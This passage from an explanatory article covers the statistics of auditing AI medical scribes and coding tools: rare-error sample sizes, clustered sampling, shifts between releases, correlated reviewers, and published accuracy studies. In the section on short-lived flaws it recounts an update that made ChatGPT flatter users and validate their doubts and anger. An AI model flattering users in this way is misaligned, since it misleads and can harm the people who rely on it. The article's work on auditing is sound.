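| 30,000 notes, 3 bad | 140 | 500 | 1,290 |

If the 100 clean notes were claims, a contractor could demand no repayment, and the biller might reasonably say that it had passed the audit. But the hospital still can't rule out that nearly 3 percent of its notes are dangerous, so the sample gives it almost no assurance. Anyone who cites a clean Medicare audit as proof that an AI tool is safe has confused the lower confidence limit, which is used to set the repayment demand, with the upper limit, which shows how common dangerous errors could be.

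The choice of limit also determines which party a small sample puts at a disadvantage. In a repayment audit, that party is Medicare. If a vendor has to show that the upper limit is acceptable before a hospital will use its tool, the vendor has to supply enough reviews. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes this kind of test for self-driving cars, based on the upper confidence limit of their fatal crash rate.

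A small sample can still show that a tool is bad. If one note in a sample of 100 is dangerous, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the rate of dangerous notes is above one in 2,000. If its limit was one in 10,000, it could reject the tool, whereas accepting it would take about 30,000 notes without a dangerous one.

### Detecting, estimating and comparing

Finding one bad note shows that an error occurs. It takes many more reviews to estimate how often, and usually more still to show that a new release makes the error less often than the old one. With a true rate of one in 10,000, the sample sizes are:

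| Purpose | Bad notes expected | Notes to review |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least one bad note, with 95% probability | 3 | 30,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence | 30 | 300,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence | 96 | 960,000 |
| Show that a new release has half the old rate | 71 | 470,000 from each release |
| Show that a new release has a rate 20% lower | 640 | 3.5 million from each release |

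The last two rows are based on a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Confirming a 20 percent improvement would take seven million reviews, which is more than the number of notes the health system produces in a year, so no audit could do it in that time.

The precision of an estimate depends on the number of errors in the sample. The count of a rare error typically varies by about its own square root from one sample to another, so a count of 100 is uncertain by about 10 percent and a count of four by about half. The second row of the table is the "Rule of 30", which engineers use to test fingerprint readers and similar devices. A presentation published by NIST (2015), the US standards agency, shows how to plan a test with the rule by choosing a sample size that should produce 30 errors at the expected rate. A tester who instead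 continues until 30 errors appear can't know the sample size in advance.

Self-driving cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles of test driving would demonstrate that they are reliable. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. GlobalSpec reports that estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. That is 32 times as many, the same ratio as 960,000 to 30,000 notes in the table.

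*Automated Driving System Safety* cites the RAND researchers' estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement over human drivers. By the standard formula, cars that were 20 percent safer would have only an even chance of showing it over that distance. An 80 percent chance would take about 11 billion miles.

Kaur (2026) measures how far one test result should change an evaluator's mind in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a hospital thinks the error rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or half that. After 100 clean notes, the odds in favor of the lower rate are 1.005 to 1, so the hospital has learned almost nothing. After 30,000 clean notes, they are 4.5 to 1. But a single bad note among 100 would move the odds to 2 to 1 in favor of the higher rate.

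When errors are common, a set of clean tests can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur calculates that 520 clean tests provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure when an evaluator is comparing an error rate of 1 percent with one of half a percent. Kaur also audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough to test for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones.

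Kaur also points out that a stricter scoring rule, which counts borderline cases, can make a rare failure easier to find. A hospital could, for example, count errors in the scribe's drafts before clinicians correct them. If one draft in 500 omits an allergy and clinicians catch 19 of every 20 omissions, one signed note in 10,000 will still contain this dangerous omission. Checking about 1,500 drafts gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one omission, but the hospital then has to measure separately how often its clinicians catch them.

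### Weighting errors by harm

A misspelled name and a missing allergy count equally in an overall error rate. Suppose a hospital choosing between two scribes gives each minor error one point and each grave error 1,000, because it judges a grave error to be 1,000 times as harmful.

| Per 10,000 notes | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 500 | 300 |
| Grave errors | 1 | 4 |
| All errors | 501 | 304 |
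| Harm points | 1,500 | 4,300 |

Scribe B makes about 40 percent fewer errors but does nearly three times as much harm. The hospital doesn't have to agree on the exact weight of a grave error, because Scribe B is the worse choice whenever a grave error is more than 67 times as bad as a minor one.

A sample of 400 notes from each scribe would usually make the wrong one look better. In 82 of 100 such comparisons, neither sample would contain a grave error, and the hospital would see about 20 minor errors from Scribe A and 12 from Scribe B. If Scribe A's sample contained one grave error, the estimate of Scribe A's harm would be about 17 times the true figure. These estimates are right on average over many audits, but the hospital's single audit could be far off.

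*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit for grave errors in the calculation as a precaution can backfire. Suppose the hospital has reviewed 30,000 notes from an old tool and 400 from a new one, and found no grave errors in either set. The upper limits are one in 10,000 and 75 in 10,000, so the new tool looks 75 times as dangerous only because the hospital has reviewed fewer of its notes.

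Adding up the upper limits for separate kinds of error can greatly overstate the limit on their combined rate. If the hospital tracks 20 kinds of grave error and finds none in 400 notes, the limit for each is 0.75 percent and the sum is 15 percent. But because none of the 400 notes contained a grave error, the limit for all 20 kinds combined is also 0.75 percent.

The article recommends being "candid" instead, which means stating what earlier evidence suggests and combining it with the new sample. If earlier releases produced three grave errors in 30,000 notes, the hospital could start from a rate of one in 10,000, and 400 clean notes from a new release would hardly change that estimate. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes the new release resembles the old ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Lorenzo similarly argues against judging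 self-driving cars by their accident-free miles alone, since nobody would build one without many precautions. He adds that "strong claims remain hard to prove", because confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

### The "Verification Tax"

All these sample sizes grow as errors become rarer, which suggests that progress in AI makes auditing harder. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) develops this idea into a set of theorems and sums it up as "better models are harder to audit".

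The theorems concern calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated coding tool reports 99 percent confidence in each of 1,000 codes, about 990 of them are right. Calibration matters to a hospital that sends out the tool's most confident codes without human review.

Wang finds that when the number of reviews multiplied by the error rate is below about 1, no method can reliably detect a gap between confidence and accuracy as large as the error rate itself. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the threshold is about 10,000 reviews. With fewer reviews, the auditor expects to find less than one error, so a tool that errs as often as its confidence implies will produce much the same samples as one that errs twice as often.

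The chance of seeing an error rises smoothly with the number of reviews, although Wang calls the threshold sharp. It is 39 percent at half the threshold, 63 percent at the threshold and 95 percent at three times it. The proof also doesn't establish exactly where the threshold lies. For an error rate of 1 percent, the threshold would be 100 reviews, but Wang's calculation proves detection impossible only below 15. Crossing the threshold is not enough, either. An auditor needs about 90,000 reviews to tell an error rate of one in 10,000 from two in 10,000, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the higher rate.

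Measuring the gap is harder than detecting it, because the auditor doesn't know which confidence levels it occurs at. With m reviews of randomly chosen outputs and an error rate of ε, the best possible worst-case uncertainty is roughly the cube root of Lε/m, where L is the maximum rate at which the gap can change with confidence. If the auditor chooses which confidence levels to test, the uncertainty falls to about √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L.

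Suppose the error rate is one in 10,000 and an auditor wants to measure the gap to within that same amount. With constants ignored and L set to 1, she needs about 100 million random reviews, but only about 10,000 if she chooses which confidence levels to review. Each review supplies limited information, so choosing can't push the uncertainty below √(ε/m). Wang's theorem covers only auditors who choose by confidence alone, so it doesn't measure what a hospital would gain by using other knowledge, such as picking notes that mention an allergy.

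Most of the audits a hospital needs are about accuracy, which is easier to measure than calibration. For a model that gets 16 percent of the MMLU exam's 14,042 questions wrong, Wang puts the smallest reliable difference at about 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration. Some of Wang's examples confuse the two. On the exam's 1,534 professional law questions, one model scores 72 percent and two others score 68. Wang dismisses this 4-point difference as noise because it is smaller than the 17.5-point minimum for calibration, but the scores measure accuracy, for which Wang's formula gives a minimum of about 2.3 points.

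The theorems also describe worst cases. Wang shows that if a tool's overconfidence follows a simple pattern that a single number can correct, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as in ordinary sampling. Another theorem holds that an evaluator without the right answers can misjudge calibration by at least half the full scale, even if it is a capable AI model. The proof compares two hypothetical tools, one well calibrated and one badly calibrated, whose outputs look identical. The result doesn't apply to a reviewer who can establish the right answer from the recording of the visit.

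Whether better models are harder to audit depends on whether the auditor wants absolute or relative precision. With 10,000 reviews, the typical uncertainty is 0.1 percentage points for an error rate of 1 percent, and 0.01 points for a rate of 0.01 percent. The uncertainty is ten times smaller for the better model, but it is as large as that model's entire error rate, compared with a tenth of the rate for the worse model.

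More accurate tools are more likely to pass a test against a fixed error limit. Suppose a hospital accepts any scribe that produces 2,995 notes without a serious error, which puts the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its serious error rate below one in 1,000. A scribe with a true rate of one in 2,000 passes 22 percent of the time, and one with a rate of one in 10,000 passes 74 percent of the time.

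The number of notes a hospital produces hardly affects the precision of an estimated error rate, but it does lower the acceptable rate if the hospital wants to limit the number of patients at risk. A health system that tolerates at most 500 dangerous notes a year needs a rate below one in 10,000 when it produces five million notes, and below one in 100,000 when it produces 50 million. The number of notes it must review without finding a dangerous one rises from 30,000 to 300,000.

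## The mathematics of errors with a shared cause

Human coders make scattered mistakes. One picks the wrong visit level, another misses a complication, and the errors look like noise in the billing data. An autonomous coding tool applies the same logic to thousands of claims, so a flaw in that logic produces a consistent pattern. Frank Cohen, a statistician who has testified in more than 300 health care compliance cases, draws this contrast in ICD10monitor's *The Algorithm Coded Claim*. He considers random chart samples useful for checking people, but he argues that 30 or 50 charts can't expose a subtle pattern across tens of thousands of claims, such as "a 2- or 3-percent anomaly" in modifier use. Modifiers are two-character additions to a billing code that can change the payment.

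If the anomaly is a wrong modifier on 3 percent of claims, a reviewer of 50 charts will probably meet it. The chance of at least one wrong claim is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 percent, and with 30 charts it is still 60 percent. The trouble is that the reviewer can't tell 3 percent from a harmless 1 percent:

| Wrong claims among 50 | Chance if 1% of all claims are wrong | Chance if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
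| None | 61% | 22% |
| One | 31% | 34% |
| Two | 8% | 26% |
| Three or more | 1% | 19% |

An auditor who knows that the normal error rate is 1 percent needs about 260 reviews for an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise to 3 percent, if she accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Smaller samples give less precise estimates. RACmonitor's *The Myth About Pass/Fail Rates for Providers* calculates that three errors in ten charts are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 6.7 to 65.2 percent.

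These figures are the same whether a person or a program made the errors. Fifty charts are just as weak a check on human coders who get 3 percent of claims wrong, so this part of Cohen's argument is an objection to small samples, not to sampling AI's work. If the anomaly is that a modifier now appears on 23 percent of claims instead of 20, nobody needs a sample, because a database can count the modifiers on every claim. Cohen recommends having people who are independent of those running the tool track such counts over time.

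### Why a random sample still works

Imagine a clinic with six notes, two of which a faulty template has spoiled. An auditor who picks two notes at random could draw any of 15 pairs, all equally likely. Six pairs contain no spoiled note, eight contain one, and one contains both. The average error rate over all the pairs is

(6 × 0% + 8 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 15 = 33%

which is exactly the true rate. If two unrelated typing mistakes had spoiled the notes instead, the 15 pairs and the average would be the same.

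Statisticians call this design-based inference. The notes are fixed, each already right or wrong, and all the randomness comes from the selection. Gregoire's *Design-based and model-based inference in survey sampling* defends the approach to foresters, who often worry that neighboring trees resemble each other. Gregoire writes that such correlation is "an irrelevant issue" for design-based inference, because only the selections have to be independent. He drew 25,000 random samples from 336 yellow poplars to estimate their total volume, and the spread of the estimates matched the formula to within 0.1 percent. CMS relies on the same reasoning when it treats the overpayment on each closed claim as a fixed amount.

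Model-based inference instead treats the notes as the product of a random process. Royall's *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory* describes estimating an average as predicting the values of the unsampled units. That prediction requires an assumption about how the sampled notes are related to the others, so correlation matters in this approach. According to *To model or not to model?*, survey sampling is perhaps the only area of statistics that works mainly without such models.

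An auditor who draws a simple random sample from a finished set of notes doesn't need a model either. But correlated errors are a problem if she samples notes in groups, checks notes from only a few points in time, wants to predict errors in future notes, or relies on reviewers who make the same mistakes as the tool.

### Sampling in groups

A health system with several hundred clinics might choose 20 of them at random and review 50 notes from each. If the notes from one clinic share a template, the auditor learns much less from the fiftieth than from the first. The design effect measures this loss. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit the statistician Leslie Kish with coining the term in 1965.

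To derive it, score each note 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The sample has k groups of m notes. Scores in the same group have an intraclass correlation of ρ, and scores in different groups have no correlation. The variance of one group's total then consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The total for all k groups has k times this variance. Dividing that total by the km notes gives the error rate, and divides the variance by (km)²:

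(σ² / km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A simple random sample of the same size would have a variance of σ² / (km). The design effect is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 20 groups of 50 notes and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 15.7, so the 1,000 reviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 64 notes. If the reviewers find errors in 10 percent of the notes, the 95 percent interval is plus or minus 7.4 percentage points, compared with the 1.9 points an auditor would report by ignoring the grouping.

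The value of 1,000 reviews depends on how the auditor spreads them:

| Groups × notes in each | Worth if ρ = 0.03 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 × 5 | 893 | 455 | 200 |
| 50 × 20 | 637 | 149 | 50 |
| 20 × 50 | 405 | 64 | 20 |

In the last column, all notes in a group are alike, so reading one is as good as reading them all. The effective sample size is then the number of groups, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* points out.

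For yes-or-no results, ρ is the variance of the groups' true error rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. If half of the clinics get 5 percent of their notes wrong and the other half 15 percent, the overall rate is 10 percent and ρ is about 0.03. Separate teams of human coders could easily differ by that much. If instead one clinic in five uses a faulty template and gets 42 percent of its notes wrong, while the others get 2 percent wrong, the overall rate is still 10 percent, but ρ is nearly 0.3.

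Household surveys show a similar range. Kalton and colleagues report that ρ is near zero for many variables, such as age and sex, and about 0.03 to 0.05 for some others. It can be much higher when a whole village shares a trait, such as access to a clinic. Each estimate in a survey therefore has its own design effect. An audit that samples records in groups can give a precise rate for misspelled names, which occur everywhere, but be nearly worthless for measuring errors that come from one template.

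Reading more notes from the same groups hardly helps. With ρ at 0.3, ten notes from each of 20 clinics are worth 54 independent reviews, and 50 notes from each, or 1,000 in total, are worth 64. No number of notes from those clinics can be worth more than 67. If the 1,000 notes instead come from 100 clinics, ten from each, they are worth 270.

Groups of unequal size reduce precision a little further. Kalton and colleagues give an example with five groups of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40. The average size is 20, but the formula should use 26 because the large group carries more weight. At a ρ of 0.3, these 100 reviews give as much precision as about 12 independent reviews, rather than the 15 calculated from the average size.

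Survey organizations accept such losses because interviewers have to travel. A health system that keeps its notes in one database can draw 1,000 single notes from all its clinics at the same cost, which removes the design effect. A system with only 20 clinics that samples 50 notes from each also avoids the problem, because the clinics are then strata and the differences between them no longer add to the chance variation. In the example with the faulty template, those 1,000 reviews would be as precise as about 1,400 from a simple random sample. The figure of 64 applies when the 20 clinics represent hundreds of others.

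### Sampling at a few moments

A health system that produces five million notes a year produces about 13,700 a day. Suppose a faulty update makes its AI scribe leave the allergies out of 20 percent of notes, and the vendor withdraws the update after three days. By then the scribe has written about 8,200 faulty notes. If the auditor reads 400 notes from the first day of each month and the update was live from the 10th to the 12th, she has no chance of finding any of them, because her results are accurate only for the days she sampled.

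A flaw that lasts three days and starts at a random time has about a 10 percent chance of being live on a monthly audit day. Auditing one day a week raises that chance to only 43 percent.

The auditor can remove the gap by drawing her 400 notes from the whole month. The three bad days then make up a tenth of the sample, and she should find about eight faulty notes, though perhaps weeks after the damage. Reviewing 13 notes every day takes about the same amount of work and gives her a roughly 95 percent chance of finding a faulty note on the first bad day. This works because the flaw is common while it lasts. If it spoiled only 1 percent of notes on the bad days, she would have about a one in three chance of finding a faulty note over all three days.

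AI companies have reported several flaws that lasted only days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, recognized the problem by Sunday and began to withdraw it on Monday. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports a bug that degraded some answers from two Claude models between August 26 and September 5. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed its programming tool, Claude Code, to write no more than 25 words between actions. The limit lowered the quality of the code, and the company removed it after four days, according to LeadDev.

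In that case, Anthropic had changed the instructions but not the model, so a customer who recorded only the model's name would have seen no new release. The change was also one of three overlapping changes that affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic had similar difficulty in 2025, when it could hardly distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

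Auditors should therefore keep the date of every error. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on industrial quality, warned in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) that averages and standard errors hide the information in the order of the data. Eight omissions in 400 notes make an error rate of 2 percent whenever they occur, but a chart by date would show whether all eight fell within three days.

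### Predicting the next release

Deming distinguishes two kinds of study by how people use the results. A buyer who tests a shipload of ore to decide how much to pay for it is making an enumerative study, which concerns only the ore in the ship. Someone who compares two drugs to decide which one to give future patients is making an analytic study. Testing all the ore would fully answer the buyer's question, apart from measurement error. But even a study of every patient treated last year would be inconclusive about next year's patients, because conditions change.

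Deming illustrates the confusion with a letter from a large airline promising that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before the fleet entered service. He asks how past tests could cover all future conditions.

The same gap can be large for an AI scribe. Suppose that an auditor reads every note from the present release, makes no mistakes, and finds that 0.1 percent are wrong. Her result has no sampling error at all. The vendor then announces a new release. There is a 5 percent chance that it contains a flaw that spoils 10 percent of notes, and otherwise it will be as good as the old one. The expected error rate is

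0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.595%

or nearly six times what the perfect audit found. In a million notes, this is an average of 5,950 wrong ones, although the actual number will be close to either 1,000 or 100,000. The unlikely bad release accounts for 84 percent of the expected errors, and no amount of further work on the old release would reveal anything about it.

The design effect gives the same answer in another form. If each release is a group, the intraclass correlation in this example is only about 0.08, but the groups are so large that a million notes from one release provide about as much evidence about releases in general as 13 notes from 13 different releases.

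The 5 percent is an assumption that can't be estimated from any sample of notes. The hospital could estimate it from the vendor's past releases, but there are few of them. One bad release in 20 is compatible with a long-run share of anywhere from 0.1 to 25 percent, which puts the expected error rate of the next release between about 0.1 and 2.6 percent. Deming goes further, arguing that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study. He would leave that judgment to people who know the subject, in this case engineers who know what the vendor changed. Their estimate may be rough, but a hospital that carries over the old error rate is in effect estimating that the chance of a bad release is zero.

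A small test of the new release helps far more than a large audit of the old one. If the hospital reviews 50 notes and rejects the release when two or more are wrong, it will catch a bad release 97 percent of the time and reject a good one about once in 800 times. If the release passes, the chance that it is bad falls from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the expected error rate falls from 0.6 percent to about 0.12 percent. A sample of 50 is large enough to distinguish a 10 percent error rate from a 0.1 percent rate, though it is too small to distinguish 3 percent from 1 percent.

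The calculation assumes that the 50 notes resemble those the scribe will write later and that reviewers recognize the flaw when they see it. Before its release, OpenAI's flattering update generally did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test measured flattery. OpenAI also thinks that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem in combination, so testing each change alone cannot replace testing the complete release.

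### Reviewers who share the flaw

If reviewers overlook errors, more reviews only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong error rate. Random selection protects against an unlucky choice of notes, but reviewers can still misread the notes selected. Roderick Little's *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* lists such measurement errors among the problems that design-based inference can't handle without a model.

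A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. When each misses a share q of the errors and their misses have a correlation of c, the share that both miss is

q² + c × q(1 − q)

If each reviewer misses 20 percent of the errors (q = 20 percent), two independent reviewers both miss 4 percent. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 12 percent, and at a correlation of 1 they both miss 20 percent, so the second reviewer adds nothing. The correlation is probably high when an AI reviewer runs on the same model as the scribe, but only experiments can measure how often two models err together.

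Human reviewers can also make the same mistake if they all work from the same faulty evidence. If the scribe's error is already in the signed note, one reviewer with the recording is more useful than any number of reviewers without it.

Cohen objects in *The Fundamental Flaws of Extrapolation in Government Healthcare Auditing* that Medicare multiplies its auditors' errors and disagreements when it projects results from a sample to thousands of claims. Projection multiplies any mistake in a sample. If some reviewers are too strict and others too lenient, their mistakes partly cancel, but a flaw that all of them share pushes every result in the same direction.

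### Tracing one error to the rest

A shared cause also means that finding one error can help the auditor find the rest. A scribe that writes "milligrams" whenever someone mentions a dose in micrograms, which happens in 0.5 percent of visits, will make 25,000 errors in five million notes. An auditor who reviews about 600 notes has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of these errors and should expect to find three. Because one flaw caused them all, she can then search for every note that gives a dose in milligrams for a drug that doctors prescribe in micrograms. If each error had a separate cause, she could correct only the three she found. The vendor can also stop the error for all its customers with one correction.

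The auditor first has to notice that the errors have something in common, and coincidences can mislead her. Suppose she finds ten errors and the hospital uses 50 templates equally often. Even if the templates are unrelated to the errors, at least two of the ten will come from the same template 62 percent of the time. Three will come from the same template only about 4 percent of the time. Two errors from one template are a reason to read a few more notes from that template, and three are fairly strong evidence that the template is causing errors.

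Ordinary billing software has already produced such a case. In 2010 the New York State Comptroller alerted Continuum Health Partners, a hospital group, that a software error had caused it to wrongly bill Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. By February 2011, an employee had compiled a list of about 900 claims worth over $1 million, which included every claim the error had affected. The government alleged in its complaint that 444 claims had been wrongly submitted, according to Healthcare Finance News, so about half of the list was probably in order. A search for records affected by a shared flaw will often include unaffected ones, so someone has to check the results.

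Continuum dismissed the employee and took about two years to finish repaying the money. HHS-OIG's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $2.95 Million Settlement With Hospital Group* (2016) reports that the group and its hospitals settled a fraud suit over the delay for more than three times the roughly $800,000 at issue. Medicare's current rule on overpayments also refers to the cause. The repayment deadline can be suspended while a provider investigates related overpayments that may come from the "same or similar cause or reason", according to eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*.

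Tracing an error is harder with a language model than with Continuum's software, because the model may make the error in only some of the notes that fit the pattern. The search therefore produces a list of notes that may be wrong. The hospital can read a random sample of them to estimate how many are wrong, and a second sample from outside the list to check for errors the search missed. It also needs a log of the release, template and settings behind each note. The vendor's correction doesn't repair the notes already in patients' files, and the hospital should test it like any other new release.

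Some flaws can't be found by searching the notes. If a scribe omits an allergy, the note looks just like that of a patient who has none. Vivian Voss describes a similar problem with document scanners. Their compression software sometimes replaced one figure with another that looked normal, and people reported wrong numbers in documents ranging from a bridge calculation to medication doses. In 2015, Germany's federal security office declared this kind of compression unsuitable for offices that scan legal records and then destroy the paper, because nobody could check the copy afterwards. A hospital that deletes the recording of a visit as soon as the clinician signs the note has the same problem finding an omitted allergy, even if it knows which release was at fault.

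## Studies of how accurate AI notes and codes are

Studies that compared AI drafts with the visits they described found serious mistakes much more often than the one note in 10,000 assumed in the calculations for rare errors. At the University of California, Davis, physicians judged that 19 of 356 drafts, or 5.3 percent, contained an error that could do serious harm if left uncorrected. An auditor who read 59 drafts like these would have a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one such error. It is much less certain how many of these errors remain in the signed note, because that depends on what clinicians notice.

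### Errors in the drafts

In the Davis study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked 31 physicians in the summer of 2024 to rate AI-drafted notes of their own visits. The physicians had first-hand knowledge of the visits but rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours later.

Other researchers use scripted or recorded visits so that they know exactly what the scribe heard. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had medical residents read scripts aloud to two commercial scribes and then look for errors in the drafts. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribes and graded the notes against lists of key facts. The largest of these comparisons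 is *One note in three*, in which Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. AI models searched the notes for failures and then tried to refute each finding. Two clinicians checked samples of the findings that were not refuted, and one upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12.

| Study | Notes | Who judged | Errors found | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
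| Taylor and colleagues | 356, real visits | The treating physicians | In 32% of notes | In 5.3% of notes |
| Biro and colleagues | 44, scripted visits | Residents who had read the scripts | In 70% of notes, 2.9 per note | Not rated |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70, simulated visits | Researchers with lists of key facts | 26% of key facts wrong or missing | 3.0 per note with potential for moderate to severe harm |
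| Fox and colleagues | 565, recorded or invented visits | AI models | In 31% of notes | 77% of the confirmed failures |

The rates are hard to compare because the researchers counted different things. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47 percent of 12,999 sentences from AI notes. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall independently, 36 percent of notes would contain invented content at that rate, which is slightly higher than the figure of 31 percent of notes.

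The strictness of the reviewers can matter even more. Fox and colleagues took a fifth of their notes and had one of the models judge the same suspected failures twice. It confirmed a failure in 28 percent of the notes when told to reject anything it could defensibly dispute, and in 97 percent when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The two clinicians also saw 13 suspected failures that the strict review had rejected and considered all 13 genuine, which suggests that 31 percent is a low estimate for these notes. However, the scribes had no patient record to consult, and excluding the names, sexes and dates they invented lowers the rate to 25 percent.

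Clinicians' overall impressions are more favorable. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), clinicians in a Hawaii medical group gave 87 percent of 494 notes one of the top two ratings for accuracy. But a note that is accurate overall can still contain a dangerous mistake. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use scribes, 44 percent reported finding errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documentation.

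An error rate for AI notes also doesn't help much in deciding whether to adopt a scribe unless somebody judges human notes the same way. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor's study that did this and found invented content in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' own notes for the same visits. The vendor had an interest in the result, and the test may have been strict, since a fifth of physicians' notes failed it. Still, the 11-point gap is more informative than either figure alone.

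### Where the errors concentrate

Some facts seem to be hard for every scribe. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, the five scribes each got wrong or left out between 17 and 46 percent of the key facts. If they had failed independently at those rates, all five would have failed on the same fact for about 0.1 percent of facts. All five failed on 4.3 percent, more than 40 times as often. A hospital that checked one scribe's notes against another's would not find these errors.

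Errors also cluster in certain notes. Biro and colleagues counted 127 errors in 44 drafts. If the errors had been spread at random, only two or three drafts would have had no errors, but 13 had none. The average number of errors per note is therefore a poor guide to how many notes need correction.

The clearest clusters of errors each came from one product or one kind of visit. In the study by Fox and colleagues, all 53 omissions of a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient came from one scribe, and they appeared in both of its note templates. The other two scribes recorded what patients said on the telephone as physical examination findings. In one call, the clinician explained that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the rash under examination findings.

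The overall failure rate does not show this pattern. It was 21, 40 and 42 percent for the three products, an intraclass correlation of only about 0.05, but the rate of dropped diagnoses differed greatly between products. An auditor who plans a sample around the overall rate may therefore underestimate how much grouping matters for dropped diagnoses, the error she most needs to find.

Language is another source of clusters. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested two scribes on five staged visits in Spanish and English, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12. They repeated eight and ten, respectively, of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, but three and two of the ten in interpreting the clinician's. The sample is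 small, but the difference is large and appears in both products. The paper also cites earlier research on disparities in speech transcription between racial and ethnic groups, which could produce similar clusters by speaker.

The evidence on specialties is thinner. Ratings at Davis were similar across specialties, but family and internal medicine supplied 83 percent of the notes and pediatrics only 18 notes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of research on scribes, describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes matched those of human scribes for adults but were worse for children. The British doctors reported more errors when several people were in the room, which is normal when the patient is a child. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a cardiology clinic's AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for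 plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun.

Tracking how much clinicians edit each draft might cost hospitals less, but it may not be a reliable way to find clusters. In the Davis data, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34 percent of the words, compared with 8 percent in family practice, yet they gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. They were probably rewriting for style. A sudden change in one doctor's editing may still be worth checking.

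Clustering by software release is the hardest kind to study. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three products, so they could only record the date of each note.

### How accurate automated coding is

GAO reports one developer's statement that its software coded with more than 95 percent accuracy at a health system with five hospitals. GAO does not say how many records the figure covers, who judged them or what counted as a correct code. It also says that few independent studies have evaluated these tools.

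Published studies usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's codes that match the reference codes with the share of the reference codes that the tool found. If the tool and the human coder each assign ten codes to a record and six match, F1 is 60 percent.

The mix of records tested can change a tool's score considerably. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes a coding model with an F1 of 71 percent across all kinds of hospital stay. When the many routine dialysis sessions were excluded, leaving about 32,000 complex stays, the F1 was 58 percent. These are internal results, but they show how a vendor could report a high figure by including a large share of easy records in its test.

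The type of code can matter even more. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on hospital discharge summaries. One was a fixed sequence of steps that Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Code Like Humans*. They had already noted its "blind spots", codes that it assigned too rarely. Running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, the system scored between 48 and 61 percent on a sample of 150 records, depending on how common the codes were. On codes for injuries and their external causes, it scored between 1 and 3 percent.

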